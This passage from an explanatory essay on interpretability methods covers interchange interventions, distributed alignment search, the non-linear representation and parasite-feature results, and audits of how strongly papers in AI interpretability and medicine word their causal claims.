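Here L_i is the detailed model after an intervention i, and "Run" computes the values of all its variables. The map τ translates those values into values of the simple model's variables, while ω translates the intervention. The equation means we get the same result whether we intervene on the detailed model and then translate, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model. If this holds for all the interventions being considered, H is a causal abstraction of L.

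Xia and Bareinboim object that such definitions assume we already have both the detailed model and the simple one. A nutritionist, for example, doesn't have the equations of the human body. But a researcher who studies a neural network does have the network's equations, and can use them to test the simple model directly.

### Swapping a partial sum

The basic test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction of the result. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers. We hypothesize that it first computes S = first + second and then adds the third number, and we suspect that a particular activation holds S.

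We choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the hypothesised model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If we run the model on the base but replace its S with the source's, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, we run it on the source, record the activation, copy it into a run on the base and let the network finish. An output of 12 is evidence for the hypothesis. The output would be 6, as usual for the base, if the activation had no effect, and 15, as for the source, if it carried the whole answer.

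This is only weak evidence, because with this pair of inputs the swap would also give 12 (1 + 11) if the activation held the sum of the second and third numbers. A source of (4, 6, 9) would distinguish the two possibilities.

| What the activation holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| first + second | 12 | 13 |
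| second + third | 12 | 16 |
| first + third | 12 | 15 |
| the total | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) / (all swaps)

With n inputs there are n² pairs of base and source, so researchers usually test a sample. An accuracy of 100 per cent on all pairs would mean that the activation plays the same part in the network as S does in the hypothesis. A network can do its task perfectly and still score badly, which according to the Stanford AI Lab means that it has found a good solution that doesn't follow the hypothesised model. If it matters for safety or fairness that the network follows that model, developers can include swaps in its training and reward the outputs that the hypothesis predicts.

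### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, a single neuron rarely represents a variable such as S. Geiger and colleagues describe a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking in children and animals. It shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural hypothesis is that the solver compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network trained on this task, researchers could not find sets of neurons that behaved like the two intermediate results. They did find coordinates that behaved this way after rotating the space of activations, so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of many neurons.

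Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher writes down the hypothesised model, picks a place in the network and decides how many coordinates, k, the variable may occupy. For a rotation R, the swap is then

h_new = R⁻¹( first k coordinates of R h_source, other coordinates of R h_base )

That is, the procedure rotates both sets of activations, copies k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back. The network then finishes its run from h_new. Training adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used in training.

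### Four hypotheses about one model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of the method, which also learns how many coordinates to use, to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say "yes" if an amount of money fell between two limits and "no" otherwise. All the figures were between $0.00 and $9.99. The limits were $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. With these restrictions, Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time.

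They compared four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly. Alpaca's ordinary answers therefore could not show which one it followed, but swaps can, because the causal models predict different results for them. For example, the base might be an amount of $1.00 with limits of $2.00 and $7.00, where the answer is no, and the source an amount of $5.00 with limits of $3.00 and $8.00, where the answer is yes. If the swapped variable is "the amount is above the lower limit", the swap makes it true in the base run. Since $1.00 is also below the upper limit, the answer should become yes. If the variable is the midpoint of the limits, the swap moves it from $4.50 to $5.50, which is even further from $1.00, so the answer should still be no.

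| Hypothesis | Variable to swap | Prediction in the example | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | whether the amount is above the lower limit | yes | 85% or more | about 50% |
| Both limits | the same, plus whether it is below the upper limit | yes, if only the first is swapped | 85% or more | about 50% |
| Midpoint | the midpoint of the limits | no | about 72% | about 60% |
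| Interval | the two limits as a unit | no | about 72% | about 60% |

The first two hypotheses scored about as high as they could, since Alpaca's own mistakes mostly limit the score to 85 per cent. They are also compatible, because the second adds a variable to the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca solves the task by checking the limits, and the result held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

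The rotation matrix had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the scores are the best from several layers, several tokens and three training runs. A search this large could produce a high score by luck. A random rotation is a weak control because it involves no search. The two failed hypotheses are a better control, because the same search reached only 72 per cent for them. Their scores still beat the random rotation by about 12 points, so merely beating that baseline is poor evidence that a hypothesis is right.

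### Maps that fit any hypothesis

A rotation is a simple kind of map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this simplicity, and some researchers think that networks represent certain concepts in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

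1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output is reachable from some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for an untrained language model of the usual design, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but existing language models seem to satisfy it.

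Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. By the second condition, the activations identify the input that produced them. When a swap combines part of the source's record with part of the base's, the map can therefore translate that combination into any activations, including, by the third condition, some that the rest of the network turns into the predicted output. In the adding network, the map could look up the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and supply activations that lead to 12, even if the network never computes the partial sum that the hypothesis attributes to it.

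A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps in the form of reversible neural networks. They began with a three-layer network that compared two pairs. With rotations, accuracy for the natural hypothesis fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were kept. The most flexible map scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

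They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task from the IOI circuit, choosing which of two names comes next. The hypothesis was that the model represents whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but flexible maps fitted the hypothesis to models of every size, and fitted it perfectly to untrained copies. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, while the most flexible map scored close to 100 per cent from the start. Rotations got close to 100 per cent only once the model was fully trained. These experiments go further than the proof, which assumes that the network solves the task.

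Some of the results make the problem less serious. One strange algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible maps were still too small for it. The flexible maps for the name task also failed when the test used names that weren't in the training data, apparently because they had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the order.

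### What the restriction is for

Geiger and colleagues compare this theorem to a problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if running a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any object runs almost any program. A common reply was that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. The theorem strengthens the argument because its maps do meet this requirement, in the sense that every swap has the predicted result.

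They accept the conclusion for a minimal sense of "implements". Anyone who has the map can use it to control the network exactly as the hypothesis says, and for one fixed set of inputs it is hard to see what more a causal account could add. But they say that not every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces really uses the three-step method, the child should also manage with arrows if they can tell up from down, but we couldn't predict this from a lookup table.

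This gives a reason to restrict the maps that doesn't depend on rotations being special. A map is good if what it finds still holds for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variations of a task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and task. Sutter and colleagues also regard generalisation as crucial, and advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly. They admit that they cannot formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results.

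The same approach gives "represents" a stricter meaning than a probe can support. Geiger and colleagues list three requirements: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information for the task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. For example, suppose a network is given two different faces and answers incorrectly. If its "same face" variable had the value yes on that run, the variable misrepresented the faces, which helps explain the mistake.

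Other researchers have restricted the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several valid maps between the same two causal models, and allows only linear maps that never make a set of activations larger. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when two models agree on all corresponding interventions, this doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, the map must also assign each one a separate block.

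### False positives with linear maps

Sutter and colleagues (2025) wrote that the problem doesn't arise with linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a related one does. For example, suppose that at some layer of the adding network, h₁ is the total of the three numbers, and h₂ is the first plus the second minus the third. The network outputs h₁ and ignores h₂. It computes the total in one step, so it never adds the third number to a partial sum. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 always equals the sum of the first two numbers, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 always equals the third.

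For the base (1, 2, 3), the activations are (6, 0), so these halves are 3 and 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), the activations are (15, 3), so the halves are 9 and 6. Swapping the first half gives 9 and 3, which convert back to activations of (12, 6). The network then outputs 12, which matches the hypothesis. The outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis scores 100 per cent with a linear map, even though the network ignores h₂.

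Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. The map joins a direction along which the inputs differ to another direction that controls the output, although the network doesn't connect the two this way. In the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, the controlling direction was dormant on ordinary inputs, whereas here it can be one the network uses all the time. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always join two such directions if the groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

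To show that this happens in practice, they tested the plainly false hypothesis that in English a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They used a Pythia model with a billion parameters, which normally gets such verbs right. When their maps were rotations followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, swapping the supposed variable strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

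Nobody would believe that hypothesis, so the false positive does no harm. Their second case is more worrying because it involves a variable that a published benchmark had proposed as plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might represent whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one, and the swaps worked well, best at layer 20.

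Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. They could also use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the link to ten came from the map. They point out that the small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores these dimensions, because networks can compensate for an ablation. For comparison, they looked for a variable that the model should have, whether the subject is singular or plural. The direction that separated singular from plural inputs also controlled the verb.

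They conclude that a high interchange intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about what the network computes. The Alpaca result is better supported than the carried one, since it used only rotations, two rival hypotheses failed, and the finding held when the prompts were changed. But the theorem also has a version for rotations, so accuracy alone cannot rule out a parasite there either.

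### A claim that can fail

Stating a causal model first gives the researcher a claim that an experiment can contradict. "Alpaca encodes the price limits" would have been compatible with almost any result. Under the midpoint hypothesis, which specifies a variable, the researcher could predict an answer for every swap. Too many of those predictions were wrong, even though computing the midpoint is a perfect way to solve the task. A probe for the midpoint could not have provided this kind of evidence against the hypothesis.

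Wu and colleagues warn, however, that the search method may be at fault when no alignment is found. With a more flexible map, the search might well have found an alignment for the midpoint. The claim being tested is therefore that Alpaca follows a certain algorithm, at a certain place, through a certain kind of map. If the kind of map is not specified, the 2025 theorem means that hardly any hypothesis can fail, so stating one no longer has an advantage.

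Suppose the bank's researchers write down a causal model in which "low income" leads to refusal, use a rotation to find that variable in the activations of the bank's model, and get the predicted decision after nearly every swap, including for new kinds of applicant. They could then say that changing these activations changes the decision in the way their causal model describes, but they would still need an ablation to show that the bank's model relies on the variable in ordinary use, and a comparison with rival causal models to show that theirs explains the decisions better. None of these experiments would show whether low income makes people fall behind on their loans.

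## Measuring how far causal wording outruns the evidence

The cases so far involve papers that other researchers had some reason to test, so they don't show how often explanations of AI models claim more than their evidence supports. Two groups tried to measure this in 2026. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. Both audits are small, and their results depend heavily on how the coders read a few common words. Medical researchers have made larger counts of causal wording, and experiments have tested how readers interpret it.

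### Verbs and methods in fifty papers

The first audit is a pilot study in an appendix to the position paper that Joshi and colleagues published at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 about the internals of AI models, selecting them to cover the main methods rather than at random, and took 186 claims from them. Each claim got two scores: the highest rung of Pearl's hierarchy that the method can reach, and the rung that the wording implies. A codebook listed what belongs on each rung.

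| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1, association | probes, records of what activates a feature, attention weights | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| 2, intervention | ablation, activation patching, causal tracing, steering, edits to weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "influences", "is sufficient for" |
| 3, counterfactual | tests that a component is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "stores", "computes", "controls", "the circuit" |

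The gap between the two scores is

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

Claiming that a model "encodes" a property on the basis of a trained probe gives a gap of 2. Claiming to have found "the circuit" on the basis of activation patching gives a gap of 1. Wording weaker than the method allows counts as 0.

One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method to score. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap above zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 44 to 63 per cent, allowing for the tendency of claims from the same paper to be alike. The gap was one rung for 76 claims (41.1 per cent) and two rungs for 23 (12.4 per cent). Most of the one-rung gaps came from papers that used third-rung words, such as "performs" or "the circuit", to describe the result of an intervention on a model.

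Joshi and colleagues also worked out the share of claims with a gap in each paper and averaged it by type of paper.

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding circuits | 16 | 64% |
| Locating knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied and production systems | 7 | 35% |

Groups of three or five papers are too small to rank, but the figure for applied work may be low because these papers tend to describe how well a method works, not what the model does inside. For example, Joshi and colleagues praise a paper on using probes to monitor a deployed system. It says that probes "may be promising" and that they "fail to generalise" in some conditions, and neither phrase is a claim about how the model computes its answers.

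Claims from abstracts had a gap about as often (72 of 135, or 53.3 per cent) as claims from elsewhere in the papers (27 of 51, or 52.9 per cent), so the limited room for qualifications in abstracts does not seem to explain the strong wording. However, the coding did not account for qualifications. It treated "may encode" as "encodes", and a paper that wrote "the circuit" in its abstract got the same score whether or not it later said that other circuits might exist. The coder's notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap.

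### A language model as coder

In the original coding, Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the papers, picked out the claims and gave both scores, with some human supervision. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and found nothing to correct in 84 per cent. Most of the mistakes were about where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the model had missed an intervention and scored the method too low.

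To test how much the results depend on the coder, Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and codebook to seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for both the wording and the gap. They had decided in advance to count values above 0.6 as substantial agreement, so agreement on the wording and the gap fell short. All seven models gave the same wording score to only 34 per cent of the claims.

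Even perfect agreement among the models would not have shown that people read the claims the same way. The models learned from much the same text, including papers in this field, so they may share its habits or make the same mistakes in interpreting it. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the comparison a check on consistency, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

The models differed on the main result. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4 per cent of the claims and Mistral Large in 65.6 per cent. Opus 4.5, working from a fixed prompt, found one in 41.9 per cent, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in the original coding. Joshi and colleagues say they expected a difference because the original session involved repeated refinement and human oversight. The average for the seven models is 51 per cent, which fits their description of the result as "roughly half". But three of the seven figures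 lie clearly outside the interval of 44 to 63 per cent, which shows how much the result might change with a different set of papers but not with a different coder.

### One claim under three readings

The codebook gives the claim that a model "encodes subject-verb agreement" in some part of its activations as an example of third-rung wording. If the evidence is a probe that can predict from those activations whether the verb should be singular or plural, the codebook puts the method on the first rung. The gap is then 2, the largest possible.

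Many researchers, including some critics of probing, use "encodes" without implying that the model uses the information. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) say a representation encodes a property if the mutual information between them (how much one reveals about the other) is above some threshold. They reserve "uses" for cases where changing the property's value with Pearl's do-operator would change the model's output. On their definition, "encodes" is even weaker than "is decodable from". For example, an activation that holds only the square of a number encodes the number, because it reveals the number's size, but no probe can recover the number from it because the sign is missing. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also uses "encode" without implying use.

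The score for the probe result therefore depends on how the coder interprets the verb. The same would be true if the researcher had used activation patching.

| Meaning of "encodes" | Rung of the wording | Gap with a probe | Gap with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing that information changes the model's output | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The codebook's reading | 3 | 2 | 1 |

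All 23 claims with a two-rung gap combine a first-rung method with third-rung wording. If they all used "encodes" or "represents" in the mild sense, the share of claims with a gap would drop from 53.5 to 41.1 per cent. Some one-rung gaps, such as patching results reported with "encodes", would also disappear.

Joshi and colleagues made a smaller correction of this kind. They stopped counting a gap between wording and evidence in 12 claims where it rested only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, which left 87 of 185 claims, or 47.0 per cent, with a gap. They conclude that the wording of 47 to 54 per cent of claims is stronger than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that "roughly half" is sensitive to the coding, but that range is still too narrow, given how much the seven models differed.

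The paper's own advice to authors follows the milder reading. Its checklist for matching wording to evidence, in the same appendix, lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. An author who trained a probe and wrote "encodes" would satisfy the checklist, but the claim would have a gap of 2 under the codebook. The checklist also treats interchange interventions, the swaps that test whether a network follows a stated causal model, as counterfactual evidence, while the codebook puts them on the second rung.

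The phrase "the circuit" may well be too strong when patching has shown only that one circuit is sufficient. It implies that the circuit is unique, which depends on how many circuits would pass the same interventions, not on what would have happened on a particular run. Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the step from one sufficient circuit to the only one is "not a rung-level mismatch", yet it counts as one in the codebook. "Mechanistic", the name for the top level of wording in the codebook's detailed version, suits this mixture of verbs better than "counterfactual". A one-rung gap can therefore indicate a real shortage of evidence without being a step from Pearl's second rung to the third.

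A better codebook would not entirely solve the problem, because researchers have not settled what these words mean. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three senses of "representation" in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. In the least demanding sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires that the system could use the information, and the strictest requires that it does. Baker and colleagues describe the least demanding sense as fairly common in machine learning, but add that when a neuroscientist calls a correlation a representation, people often infer that other parts of the brain use the information.

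Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They described experiments in which a neuron or brain area responded to pictures, for example of faces, and asked whether its activity represented them. The participants were unsure which activity counted as a representation, and preferred causal descriptions such as "responding" and "processing". The survey was about brains, but people who study AI models have borrowed much of their vocabulary from neuroscience.

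Joshi and colleagues say their figure measures "surface-level interpretive risk", the chance that a reader who takes the words at face value will draw a stronger conclusion than the method supports. It doesn't measure what researchers intended, and Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite it as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They describe one paper, which they don't name, in which researchers claimed to have fully worked out the algorithm a model had learned. The wording was stronger than the methods supported, but several other groups have replicated the findings.

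### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu focused more on assumptions than on verbs, such as the assumption that a patch has not worked through a dormant pathway. They selected ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one coder answered four questions about each. Later, two people independently answered the same questions about 30 papers. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

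| Question | Result for the ten papers | Agreement on the thirty |
|---|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | 8 imply a causal claim; 2 make one openly without saying what justifies it | 0.56 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | none in a separate section; 6 in part; 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| Does the paper test an assumption? | none fully; 3 in part; 7 not at all | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score take the place of stated assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 in part; 2 no | 0.43 |

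The last question is about what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution. A paper might report that a circuit achieves 87 per cent of a model's performance as support for a causal claim, without stating what else must be true for the claim to follow. The two papers that avoided this were both critiques of existing methods, and one was Makelov and colleagues' paper on patches that work through dormant directions.

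Some scores look harsh. For example, the IOI circuit paper gets a "no" for testing its assumptions. One assumption Lin and Liu list for activation patching is that the circuit includes every pathway that matters. The paper's completeness test is directly relevant to this assumption, and the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The paper seems to deserve at least "in part", even though it never stated the assumption under a separate heading.

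A more basic flaw in the audit of 30 papers is that the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Neither found a separate section on assumptions in any paper, but such a section would be in the main text, which they did not have. So the result of 0 out of 30 cannot show that the papers lack one. Lin and Liu disclose what the coders read and explain that they wanted to audit the part of a paper that readers see first. Yet they call the absence of these sections their "robust structural finding". They report that another check, on 20 of the same papers, gave 0 out of 20, but it also used only abstracts.

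This leaves the ten papers whose main text the coder searched. None had a separate section on assumptions, which is some evidence that such sections are uncommon. But even if the ten had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to a quarter of all papers having one. Six of the ten did discuss their assumptions in part, so a paper without a separate section doesn't necessarily ignore them.

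The other results for the 30 papers depend on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. They counted 19 papers as substituting a validation score for assumptions when they settled disagreements in a paper's favor, and 26 when they did not. Those 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known critiques of patching have made authors in that area more careful. Both totals may be too high, because an author can report a score in the abstract and explain the assumptions later.

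Agreement was lowest on whether a paper states its assumptions, largely because the coders differed on whether informal remarks about limitations should count. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case for requiring a numbered list of assumptions, because it shows that assumptions aren't easy to find in current papers. But people who have seen only the abstracts may disagree because they have too little information. When another coder went through the 30 records again, agreement with the settled answers was 0.08 on this question and 0.25 on validation scores.

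### Causal wording in medical journals

Medical journals have had much longer than interpretability researchers to develop conventions for causal claims, and some tell authors to avoid causal language unless they have run a randomised trial. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined the wording of 1,170 non-randomised studies published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading journals. Each study looked at the relation between one main exposure, such as a diet or a drug, and one main outcome.

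For each study, two reviewers independently found the main sentence linking the exposure to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation (not at all, weakly, moderately or strongly). If the paper recommended an action, they also rated how far the recommendation depended on a causal relationship. A third reviewer saw their answers and decided the final ratings. The reviewers judged whole sentences because the same word can imply causation in one sentence but not in another. For example, "X lowered Y" is a causal claim, but "People with X had lower Y" may be a plain description.

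"Associate" was by far the most common linking word in the abstracts, appearing in 45.7 per cent of the studies. "Cause" was the main linking word in only nine studies. Yet the reviewers rated the linking sentence as moderately causal in 33.2 per cent of abstracts and strongly causal in 18.7 per cent. They rated only 13.8 per cent as having no causal implication.

About a third of the abstracts (400) recommended some action. In 44.5 per cent of these, the recommendation depended more on causation than the linking sentence implied. For example, a paper might report that people who walk more have fewer heart attacks, and then recommend walking. The report describes only an association, but the advice makes sense only if walking prevents heart attacks. In another 40.3 per cent, the recommendation and the linking sentence were rated equally causal, and in the rest the linking sentence was rated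 more causal.

Haber and colleagues also had reviewers read 390 of the papers in full. Four-fifths of these papers discussed how the exposure and outcome might be causally related, and a quarter included a warning about drawing causal conclusions. But fewer than 4 per cent presented a formal causal model. Explicit causal models are therefore rare in medicine too, even in papers that discuss causation.

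The reviewers often disagreed. The two independent ratings of the linking sentence matched only 35 per cent of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.29). The language models in the audit by Joshi and colleagues agreed more closely, but they worked from lists of verbs already sorted by rung, which makes agreement easier even if the sorting is wrong. When 47 of the medical reviewers rated single words, "cause" was the only one they nearly all agreed on, and 26 thought "associate" carried at least some causal implication. Haber and colleagues treat this disagreement as a finding rather than error, and suspect that years of telling authors to "just say association" have given the word a causal meaning.

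How a study classifies words also affects its result in medicine. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a program trained on 3,061 labelled sentences to sort the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts, and found a causal claim in 31.0 per cent. Haber's reviewers had rated 51.9 per cent of abstracts as moderately or strongly causal. The two studies used different samples and different classification rules. The program always counted "associated with" and hedged statements such as "may increase" as correlational.

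A document can also use stronger causal wording than the sources it cites. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) applied the same four-level scale to guidelines on diabetes care. In a random sample of 300 statements about evidence, 114 were causal, and 31 of those were more strongly causal than any of the studies they cited. The sample supported 83 recommendations to doctors, and 29 of these needed stronger causation than any of the surrounding statements expressed. Some of these jumps may be justified, because several studies that are each inconclusive can together make a strong case. The ratings cannot detect this because they only compare sentences.

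### What readers take from the wording

These counts matter mainly if readers distinguish "predicts" from "causes". Myint and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, tested a related effect in an online course on data analysis. The course had taught students to distinguish inferential analysis, which describes an association in a wider population, from causal analysis, which aims to find out what happens to one thing if another changes. In a quiz, students then read about a random sample of people in which smoking was strongly related to lung cancer, and had to identify the type of analysis. The right answer was "inferential".

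Half the students, chosen at random, also read a sentence in which the researchers explained the relationship by saying that cigarette smoke contains chemicals that make lung cells cancerous. The sentence added no information about how the researchers had collected or analysed their data. Among 5,088 students who could label the analysis inferential, causal, predictive or mechanistic, 31.8 per cent of those who read the explanation chose causal, compared with 16.6 per cent of those who didn't.

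The difference is 15.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 12.8 to 17.5. The abstract calls it "a 15.2% increase", which could suggest a rise from 16.6 to about 19 per cent, when the share actually almost doubled. Other groups of students, who had slightly different lists of wrong answers, showed differences of 14.5 and 15.8 points. When Myint and colleagues repeated the experiment later that year with 1,762 students, the differences ranged from 14.3 to 19.9 points.

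The experiment used only one example, which was unusual because most students would already have known that smoking causes lung cancer. Myint and colleagues think the effect would probably have been smaller with a less familiar relationship. The added sentence was an outright causal statement about chemicals and cells, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a single verb such as "encodes" would have. Despite the paper's title, students taking the quiz had to classify an analysis, not say what they believed about smoking.

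Readers may still infer causation when a paper avoids causal words. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) asked 142 people, mostly psychology researchers, to judge two invented non-experimental studies. Each participant read one abstract in openly causal language and the other in statistical language, such as "predicts". Participants rated a study's design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when its abstract used statistical language. They also thought the study supported policy recommendations at least as well as when the abstract used causal language, although the recommendations made sense only if the relationship was causal. Vaguer wording seems to have reduced criticism of the studies without making readers more cautious about acting on them.

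Many participants did not notice the difference in wording. Of the 127 who said how many of the abstracts had used explicitly causal language, 53 answered both and 11 answered neither. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues had set rules in advance that excluded people who failed this question, and only 55 of the 142 participants qualified, so the result is less certain than it appears from the full sample. The wrong answers are still informative, because they came from trained researchers who had just read two short texts.

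The audits and experiments are good evidence that wording in both fields often allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports, and that even trained readers disagree about which words are causal. They do not give a reliable estimate of how often such wording appears in papers about AI models. They also do not show that any finding is false, because none of them repeated the experiments behind the claims. Haber and colleagues did not assess the strength of the evidence. A claim can go beyond the study that reports it and still be true. For example, a student who called the quiz's smoking study causal was wrong about the study, but smoking does cause lung cancer.

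## Proposed rules for the word "cause" and the objections to them

Suppose researchers studying a bank's loan model report that "the low-income feature causes the model to refuse loans", based on the following experiment (the figures are invented). They trained a probe to recognise applicants who earn less than £20,000, and noted the direction it uses in one component of the model. In 200 refused applications, they replaced the value along this direction with the value from an approved application, and the model approved 120 of them. When they did the same along a random direction, it approved 6.

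Three papers from 2026 set standards that this sentence would not meet. Karimi asks for the true causal model, Joshi and colleagues ask for an exact statement of what the researchers measured, and Lin and Liu ask for a list of assumptions. None of them forbids the word "cause", but some medical journals have, and several well-known objections apply mainly to such bans.

### Requiring the true causal model

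Researchers disagree about how to explain AI models, and many attribute this to the lack of a correct explanation to compare others against. Karimi replies that there is one, and that it is whatever follows from the system's true structural causal model. Karimi sorts the questions people ask into six kinds and sets a standard for each pair.

| Subject | Questions | What a correct answer must match |
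|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What underlying factors generate them? | observations and generating factors |
| The model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | results of interventions |
| A decision | Why did the model make it? Why would it have differed for another input? | counterfactuals |

An answer is "accurate and complete" if it agrees exactly with what the true causal model implies. Karimi proves two theorems. The sufficiency theorem states that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions. This follows from the definition of a structural causal model, whose equations and distribution over background factors determine every probability on all three rungs. The necessity theorem states that any causal model that differs from the true one in an equation or in the distribution over background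 factors gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

The necessity theorem relies on an assumption that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Let M be the true model, N a rival, and Q(M) the answer that M gives to question Q. The proof then comes down to three steps:

1. If N differs from M, then Q(N) ≠ Q(M) for some question Q. This is the assumption.
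2. The correct answer to Q is Q(M). This is the definition of correctness.
3. Therefore N gives an incorrect answer to some question.

The theorem's conclusion barely goes beyond its premises, so its value depends on whether the assumption holds. Karimi defends the assumption for causal models that produce the same observations but have an arrow reversed, a difference that an intervention can reveal. But two models can have the same arrows and different equations. Let U be a hidden fair coin, with Y ← U in one model and Y ← 1 − U in the other. No observation of Y, intervention on it or counterfactual about it distinguishes the two. Their answers differ only if the question about underlying factors asks for the equations themselves, and in that case the theorem means that nobody can state the true model without knowing it.

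Even with the assumption, the theorem shows only that a wrong causal model gives a wrong answer to some question, which may not be the one someone is asking. The coin models Y = U and Y = X xor U make the same predictions for every experiment, so someone who only wants to predict experimental results can use either.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. The bank's researchers already have the true causal model of the network, which is the program, but they may still be unable to tell an applicant why the network refused the loan. Karimi recognises this, writing that even a perfect causal model of low-level features such as pixels would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they use.

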